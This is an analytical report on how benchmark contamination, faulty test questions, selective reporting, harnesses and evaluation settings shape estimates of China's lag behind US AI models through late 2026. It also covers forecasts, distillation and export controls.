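| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 1.5 | Not tested |
| o1-pro | US | 1.2 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | US | 0.9 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 12.6 | 2.9 |
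| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| o3 | US | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | US | 8.0 | 6.0 |

R1 scored about the same as o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing. This is weak evidence of parity because both got less than 5% of the points, and a test that hard can't separate models well. The low scores also don't prove that earlier AIME results came from leaks, because the models had trained mainly to produce correct final answers, and the judges often found unjustified steps in their proofs.

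R1-0528's results are more suspicious. It had the highest score on the US olympiad, but it came out about two months after the problems were made public. On the IMO, which was held after its release, it came last of the models tested. A leak would explain this, but chance might too, since each contest has only six problems. The US olympiad results also didn't clearly separate the top four models. o3 and o4-mini, like R1-0528, came out after that contest's problems were public.

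### SWE-bench Verified and other evidence on US models

The best evidence of contamination in leading US models concerns software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reveal what they remembered. All three recalled details of some tasks:

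- GPT-5.2 reproduced an official repair after seeing a short piece of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a task and its repair from the task's identification number alone.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the effect on scores is uncertain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information about this setting from the software's release notes. If recall explained all 31 successes, it added about six points to GPT-5.2's score, not counting any easier tasks where it also helped.

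If leaked questions raised only the US models' scores, a gain of six points would explain half of Claude Opus 4's 12-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 in CAISI's 2025 tests. But OpenAI tested no Chinese models, which probably learned from the same public projects. So the leak might have made China's lag in software look larger or smaller than it was, or made no difference.

Smaller US models also show contamination. Llama looked clean in the MATH-500 test, but *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists earlier findings that Llama 3.1-8B was contaminated on six of seven multilingual tests and Google's Gemma 2 9B on all seven. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, critics also suggested that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed.

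### Faulty questions

Faulty questions usually lower scores because the official answer is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the grading program rejects correct answers. This is a separate problem from leaked questions, which raise the scores of models that have memorized them.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to flag questions on which models that were strong overall did unexpectedly badly. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The number that were invalid ranged from 2 for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42 for GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Stanford HAI misreports these counts as percentages, saying that 2% to 42% of questions are invalid. The figures can't all be percentages of the 50 questions checked, because each question counts for 2% and Stanford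 HAI's list includes odd numbers such as 9% and 31%.

The share of invalid questions across all of GSM8K depends on what counts as invalid. Earlier reviewers, who looked for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, marked 88 of 997 questions (9%) as invalid. Truong and colleagues also counted grading errors, such as rejecting $7.00 when the official answer was $7, and found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100.

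Such errors don't always affect all models equally. On GSM8K, R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second from the top afterward. The faulty questions had made R1 look weaker than it was, whereas leaks can make a weaker Chinese model look equal to a US one.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model could improve much further only by passing faulty tasks, which required luck or recalling the original repair. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

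### Did leaks favor one country?

More of the published evidence of leaks concerns Chinese models, but that may be because they are easier to test. Researchers can download a Chinese base model and give it half a test question to complete, or let it keep writing after its answer. The leading US companies rarely release base models, and some hide their models' reasoning. So the fact that more Chinese models have been found contaminated doesn't show that leaks raised Chinese scores more.

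Private questions avoid much of this problem, which is why CAISI included two held-out tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparing scores on private and public questions can also show whether leaks have raised the public scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public and a private half, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on both, and none did noticeably better on the public questions. This suggests that publishing questions doesn't immediately spoil a test.

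A model that recites a test question has almost certainly seen it, but it may also have learned from a translation or close variant of a question it can't recite. The training data would resolve some of the remaining uncertainty, but open-weight developers usually keep it as secret as closed developers do. Even with the full data, a developer would have to train the same model again without the leaked questions and compare the two scores to measure how many points the leak had added.

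## How much did the choice of tests and settings shape the comparison?

A company that reports its own results chooses the tests, the rival models and the conditions. These choices can shift a model's apparent lag by months, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about as capable in DeepSeek's results as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But in CAISI's own tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

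### Two verdicts on DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places the model above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4 in reasoning, and estimates a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" rather than two. In DeepSeek's private tests of agentic work, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that US models of this level were about half a year old, which is close to the usual estimate of a seven-month lag.

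DeepSeek's table of scores also slightly favors the US models. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight tests and trailed it on 13. It beat GPT-5.4 on six, tied on one and trailed on ten. But many of the differences were only a point or two, so the models look nearly equal in the table.

CAISI's tests included three on which V4 Pro was far behind. This table compares it with GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in that evaluation:

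| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap | In DeepSeek's table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 71% | 32% | 39 points | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 44% | 34 points | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 points | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 points | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 points | Yes |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 points | No |
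| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 points | No |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 points | No |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 points | No |

DeepSeek did not report results for any of the three tests with large gaps, or for any other test of cybersecurity or abstract puzzles. In contest mathematics, V4 Pro was close to the best US models in both sets of results, although DeepSeek used different exams.

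One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model for well-known public tests. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used are not public, which fits this. But CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and V4 Pro did just as badly on it, so the model probably had real weaknesses in these subjects too. (Its 32% is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.)

The settings made a smaller difference. On SWE-bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. The two testers used different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. DeepSeek's allowed up to 500 steps, while CAISI limited each model to 500,000 tokens and counted each token the model read as less than one. The gap was 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and five points in CAISI's, though a five-point gap could also be due to chance.

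### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders can't check the results on PortBench, because CAISI built the test and keeps it private. Secrecy prevents leaks, but readers have to trust CAISI. This objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, whose questions come from a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation.

Trust matters more because CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result. The announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included a promise that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI".

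CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That rules out dropping the tests on which V4 Pro did well, but not favoring subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. CAISI had found DeepSeek weak in cybersecurity the year before.

CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to show that it was running the model correctly. The match is good evidence for the science and mathematics results but weaker evidence for the agentic ones, because GPQA is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't test whether the harness suits the model.

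Another objection concerns CAISI's equal weighting of its five domains, which gave a single puzzle test a large influence. The published scores allow a rough check of how much this mattered:

| Weighting | Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 7.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 4.8 points | 14.4 points |
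| Four domains, without abstract puzzles | 5.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Mathematics and science only | −1.6 points | 3.8 points |

These averages are cruder than CAISI's ratings, which adjust for the difficulty of each task. Still, they show that reweighting the tests changes the size of the US lead much more easily than it reverses it. V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 only if the comparison leaves out software, security and puzzles, and even then it trails GPT-5.5.

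The website Live in the Future criticizes CAISI for leaving out images, long documents and languages other than English. It adds that the lag might be only weeks in mathematics and more than a year in cybersecurity. But it is unclear whether including long documents would have helped V4 Pro. On DeepSeek's two tests with inputs of up to a million tokens, V4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven and eight points but trailed Opus 4.6 by more than nine on both.

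CAISI's settings may also have favored the US models in cybersecurity. In its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 without some of the safeguards in the public version, so that they wouldn't block its work. GPT-5.5 got the same score on CTF-Archive in May, so CAISI probably used the same setting then. Removing safeguards is a sensible way to measure a model's capabilities, but it overstates what the public could do with the model.

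The two estimates of the lag conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different sets of tests. Eight months is a reasonable estimate for CAISI's mix of subjects, while DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months applies to reasoning tests, where its model was strongest.

### Older rivals

A new model looks better when it is compared with a rival's older results. In January 2025, Moonshot compared Kimi k1.5 with o1's older AIME score, which put Kimi 3.1 points ahead instead of 1.7 points behind o1's newer score.

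DeepSeek's table for V4 Pro has the same weakness. It leaves out Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already released when V4 Pro came out. Handy AI's *Model Drop* compared V4 Pro with these newer models and found it behind on every test for which the post had scores. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Opus 4.7 scored 94.2% and V4 Pro 90.1%. The post puts the gaps at 3 to 15 points, but one of its own examples, a test of web research, shows GPT-5.5 one point ahead. DeepSeek may not have had time to add models released in the same month, but its table still compares V4 Pro with the frontier of a few weeks earlier.

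### A majority vote against a single attempt

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that the model answered each problem 64 times and xAI counted the most common answer. With a single attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% at its high setting, so Grok 3 led by almost seven points when xAI used the most common of 64 answers, but trailed by about nine with a single attempt.

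Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt earns 0.4 points on average, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts and earn the full point. If the most common answer is wrong, the vote usually earns nothing. Voting therefore raises the total score when there are many problems that the model often gets wrong but where the right answer is still its most common one.

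R1's 64 attempts at each AIME problem didn't raise its score in this way, because DeepSeek averaged them.

xAI's Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, according to Kowatek, a technology blog, though those charts compared only OpenAI's own models. A vote is a legitimate way to use a model if the buyer is willing to pay for 64 answers. It is misleading only when the rival gets one attempt.

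### Thinking budgets, harnesses and prompts

A comparison of reasoning models also depends on how much thinking each model is allowed to do. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results for the same models at several thinking settings. V4 Flash, the smaller model, uses 13 billion parameters at a time, while V4 Pro uses 49 billion.

| Test | V4 Pro, no extended thinking | V4 Pro, high | V4 Pro, maximum | V4 Flash, maximum |
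|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.0% |

On both mathematics tests, V4 Flash at its maximum setting beat V4 Pro at its high setting. Comparing two models at different settings can therefore reverse their ranking. The setting mattered much less for software repairs, where V4 Pro gained only seven points between its lowest and highest settings.

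OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case from 2025. In December 2024, a preview version scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with limited computing and 88% with far more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version released in April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The versions differed in more than thinking time. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version was a different model, adapted for chat, and that the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

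At its high setting, the released o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%, which is lower than its score at the medium setting. The foundation left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks that o3 finished were probably the easier ones.

A tester can also give models unequal token limits by accident. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token limit tenfold because models kept running out. It reran only some of the recent, high-performing models, so the older scores came from the lower limit.

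The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai to ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without this prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower, a drop at least as large as any difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on CAISI's mathematics exams. DeepSeek also used a special prompt for V4 Pro at its maximum setting, asking the model to prove that its answer was correct.

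Harnesses still made a big difference in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured the model at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. After publishing its launch post, OpenAI also changed the FrontierMath Tier 4 score it listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that the changes were corrections and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

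### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

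Epoch AI suggested that the difference might come from OpenAI using a more powerful harness or more computing, or from the choice of problems, since OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the announcement that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower result that matched Epoch AI's measurement, but the higher one became the headline figure.

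The difference was even larger for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems private to test models independently. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the other differences could explain the gap in scores.

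OpenAI's December results made it look far ahead just before R1 came out. Comparing its 25% score with an independent score for a Chinese model would have overstated the US lead, since flattering settings can favor the country that is ahead as well as the one behind.

### Private testing on Arena

Arena ratings come from users' votes on questions that companies don't control, but a company could choose which version of its model to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many versions in private and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

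Choosing the highest of several ratings produces an inflated one, even if the versions are identical, because each rating includes some luck. The expected gain depends on the number of versions and on the standard error of a rating. A rating with a margin of plus or minus 20 points has a standard error of about ten:

| Identical versions tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Expected gain with a standard error of 10 points |
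|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |

Even the gain from two versions would exceed the five points that separated R1 from o1 in February 2025.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

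LMArena, the company behind Arena, disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their ratings don't really differ. That is correct, but publishing the higher of two equally uncertain ratings still inflates the result.

LMArena's other replies are stronger. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text gives a gain of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena noted that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also said any company could test in private, and that Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, had tested more versions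 than OpenAI or xAI.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not any gain from choosing the version that Arena's users like best. LMArena considers such a gain a real improvement, but a version can please voters without being better at other work. Willison objected that private testing also hides how a company's other versions performed.

The version of Llama 4 that reached second place on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one Meta released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta denied inflating its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini reports.

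Singh and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Amazon, all US companies, tested the most versions. So if private testing distorted the comparison with China in early 2025, it probably made US models look better. The effect was most likely too small to explain the hundreds of points that Chinese models had gained since 2023.

### Checking a claim of parity

A reader can check most claims that two models are equal without running any tests:

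- Look for results from a tester who ran both models with the same harness, and prefer these to scores from two different companies.
- Look up when each rival came out, and whether a newer model or a newer score was available.
- Find out whether each score is a single attempt, an average, a majority vote or the best of several, and how long each model could think.
- Make sure that the tested version is the one people can use.
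- List the subjects that are missing, especially cybersecurity, long software tasks and abstract puzzles.
- Convert the gap into a number of questions, which may be just one on a short exam.

Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2's coding ability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 with the same harness and token limits. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 87% and 61%. In CAISI's May tests, the older Opus 4.6 had also scored higher on both than GLM-5.2 did. Z.ai's claim could still be true, because models with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. But a customer who gives each model the same limit should expect GLM-5.2 to do worse.

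## How well did the measured lag predict later models?

A lag of seven months was a good forecast for the first eight months of 2026. In that period, Chinese models matched US records on the ECI 5.3 to 9.4 months after they were set, with an average of seven months. The forecast was less reliable for single subjects such as cybersecurity. By November it was also harder to rely on, because the US frontier had jumped and Chinese developers were losing access to US chips and to the outputs of US models.

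### Seven months as a forecast

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. If that lag held, a Chinese model should have matched each US record about seven months after it was set. The table shows how long this took for every US record that a Chinese model first matched between January and August 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores from September 1.

| US record | Released | Match due | First Chinese model to reach it | Actual wait |
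|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 147.1 | April 16, 2025 | November 16, 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 27, 2026 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro, 147.5 | June 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 27 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5, 150.0 | August 7, 2025 | March 7 | GLM-5.1 (150.9), April 7 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | October 7, 2025 | May 7 | GLM-5.1 (150.9), April 7 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | November 18, 2025 | June 18 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6), May 19 | 6.0 months |
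| GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | December 11, 2025 | July 11 | Kimi K3 (157.3), July 16 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | February 5, 2026 | September 5 | Kimi K3 (157.3), July 16 | 5.3 months |

Chinese models took an average of seven months to match a US record. The prediction was furthest off for o3, which a Chinese model matched more than two months later than predicted. The other matches ranged from seven weeks early, for GPT-5.3 Codex, to a month late, for GPT-5. The average is a little too short because it leaves out US records that no Chinese model had matched yet, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, which had stood for almost six months by September 1.

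Epoch AI's own day-by-day method, with its one-point tolerance, gives a lag of 6.0 months for January to August 2026. That is perhaps a month shorter than before, but close to the forecast.

Extrapolating the recent trend would have worked much worse. Between the end of 2023 and July 2025, the US lead shrank from 9.2 points to 2.7. Continuing that trend gives parity by March 2026, but at the end of that month the US led by 9.2 points again. The lead grew between R1's release and the end of 2025, and extending that trend gives a gap of almost 12 points in mid-July 2026, when the actual gap was 5.2.

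### Forecasts made in 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, put China's leading AI company about six months behind its US rival in the middle of 2026. This was close, as Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of that summer, was about five months behind on the ECI.

The annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard. As of the publishers' last update on the forecast, Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place. Kimi K3 did take first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the code behind the visible part of websites and apps. The forecast therefore came true only if a ranking for one kind of programming counts as a major leaderboard.

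Neither forecast is a demanding test. Six months was the middle of the usual range in 2025, and leading a single leaderboard is weak evidence of the lag in months.

### Kimi K3: weeks or months?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. At release it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out 37 and seven days before it. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

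On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 put the lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

K3 scored close to Claude Opus 4.8 on both scales, just above it on Artificial Analysis's index and 0.4 points below it on the ECI. The scales differ on when US companies first reached that level. On Artificial Analysis's index, no US model beat K3 until Fable 5 came out in June, so the lag is only weeks. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level on March 5.

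The indexes probably disagree because they test different things. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and the company chooses the weights by hand. The ECI covers more subjects, including the math problems in FrontierMath, on which K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. An index dominated by agentic work is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, as scaling01 says, but a poor guide to how far behind a country is overall.

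Moonshot's own results are similarly skewed. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests it reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests covered vision or agentic work, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, praised K3's scores but suspected some tuning to benchmarks because the model seemed brittle. Epoch AI also notes some evidence in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* that open-weight developers optimize harder for benchmarks. If they do, even the ECI understates the gap.

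K3's ECI is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, the first US model to score higher would be GPT-5.2 Pro, for a lag of 7.1 months. At the top, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, for a lag of 2.8 months. K3 may therefore have been an early sign of faster Chinese progress, or it may have arrived when the measured lag predicted.

### The forecast in cybersecurity

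In 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Anyone who relied on its 2025 figure of six to ten months would have expected these capabilities later than they arrived.

The lag depended on the kind of test. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with the best US models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with one from five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also almost seven months older and was not a leading US model in cybersecurity even at release. DeepSeek's lag on long tasks was therefore longer than the headline range. AISI treats its simulation results as weaker evidence because it ran few simulations.

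AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 was the first test of this, and it did not repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
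| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Average steps completed in the network simulation, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

*The US score on ExploitBench is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.*

K3 improved on GLM-5.2, which was a month older, but remained far behind the leaders. These scores don't give a lag in months because they don't show when a US model first scored 32%. The comparison favors the US models in one respect, because the institutes switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

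### The lag in late 2026

When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, people again claimed that China had caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the best Chinese model trailed the best US one by about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months.

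The 3% comes from LiveBench, a general benchmark on which V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). A small score gap on a test with a maximum of 100 doesn't imply a short lag, and other tests from the same autumn showed much larger gaps:

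- On Artificial Analysis's index, the leaders Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model after GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 42.
- On a test of tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, V4.1 Flash 1.2% and Kimi K3 none.

The tax test exaggerates differences in the opposite way from LiveBench. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria, so a model that nearly always falls just short scores close to zero. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 3.2%.

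The ECI would be a better guide, but Epoch AI's September 1 table predates V4.1 Flash. The best Chinese score in the table is 157.3, for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's best is 155.2, for an August version of V4 Pro. Anthropic released the US model Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI put it at 174 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

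The lag on November 9 therefore depends on how much Chinese models had improved since K3:

| Best Chinese score on November 9 | First better US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 157.3 (no improvement on K3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 | 8.2 months |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 | 6.6 months |
| 162 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 5.0 months |

The lag would have fallen below five months only if V4.1 Flash had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, which is more than seven points above DeepSeek's best score in August. The lag is therefore most likely five to eight months, and seven months is still a sensible central estimate.

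The lag is the same whether the leader is Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because it depends on when US models passed the Chinese level, not on how far they have advanced since. But their further progress does widen the gap in points. Fable 5.2 was 16.7 points ahead of K3, compared with a US lead of less than ten points at the end of each of the previous three years. Even a Chinese model that scored 162 would have been 12 points behind Fable 5.2.

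The jump was unusual. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range. If the seven-month lag holds, a Chinese model should reach 174 by about June 9, 2027. The best Chinese score would have to rise by almost 19 points a year from K3 to get there. It rose at a rate of 17.5 points a year between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so Chinese developers would have to speed up slightly.

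### Distillation

If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of US ones, each US release helps them reach its level some months later, which could keep the lag roughly constant. In that case, cutting off those outputs would lengthen the lag.

Anthropic says Moonshot and other Chinese companies used millions of exchanges with its models as training data, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3. China's foreign ministry has rejected such accusations, and DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to V3's training data.

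Chinese organizations' use of US model outputs to train their own models is well documented. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show these organizations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to do this. Reuters also notes that the technique, called distillation, is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

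How much distillation contributed to K3 is unknown. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that distillation can't explain K3's performance, although OpenAI has often blamed distillation for Chinese progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed. The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed, since it came out 37 days before K3. That is long enough for a final round of fine-tuning but not for training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch.

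The Decoder sees K3's weak cyber results as support for the distillation accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about it. But a developer that paid little attention to cybersecurity would get the same results. Distillation also doesn't explain GLM-5.2's results well. Its developer, Z.ai, faces accusations of distillation too, but in CAISI's tests the model's lag was shorter in cybersecurity than overall.

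### The November 2026 chip rule and reported delays

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 threatens Chinese companies' access to the other main input, computing. Earlier export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centers abroad. The new rule uses licensing requirements to restrict their access to large amounts of this rented computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

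According to the article, which relies on anonymous sources, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, also according to the article, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

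Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose that a company is four months behind on the day of each release:

| Time between releases | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 10 months |

The effect on China as a whole would be smaller as long as other companies kept releasing strong models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all set Chinese records in the first seven months of 2026. But a rule that applies to all of them could slow them all at once.

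Chinese companies can also adapt. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. No independent results yet show whether that is true. The rule came too late to affect 2026 models, so their record is not evidence of how well the forecast will hold under it.

### Stronger models that US companies have not released

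All of these lags are between released models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios article from November 2026, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

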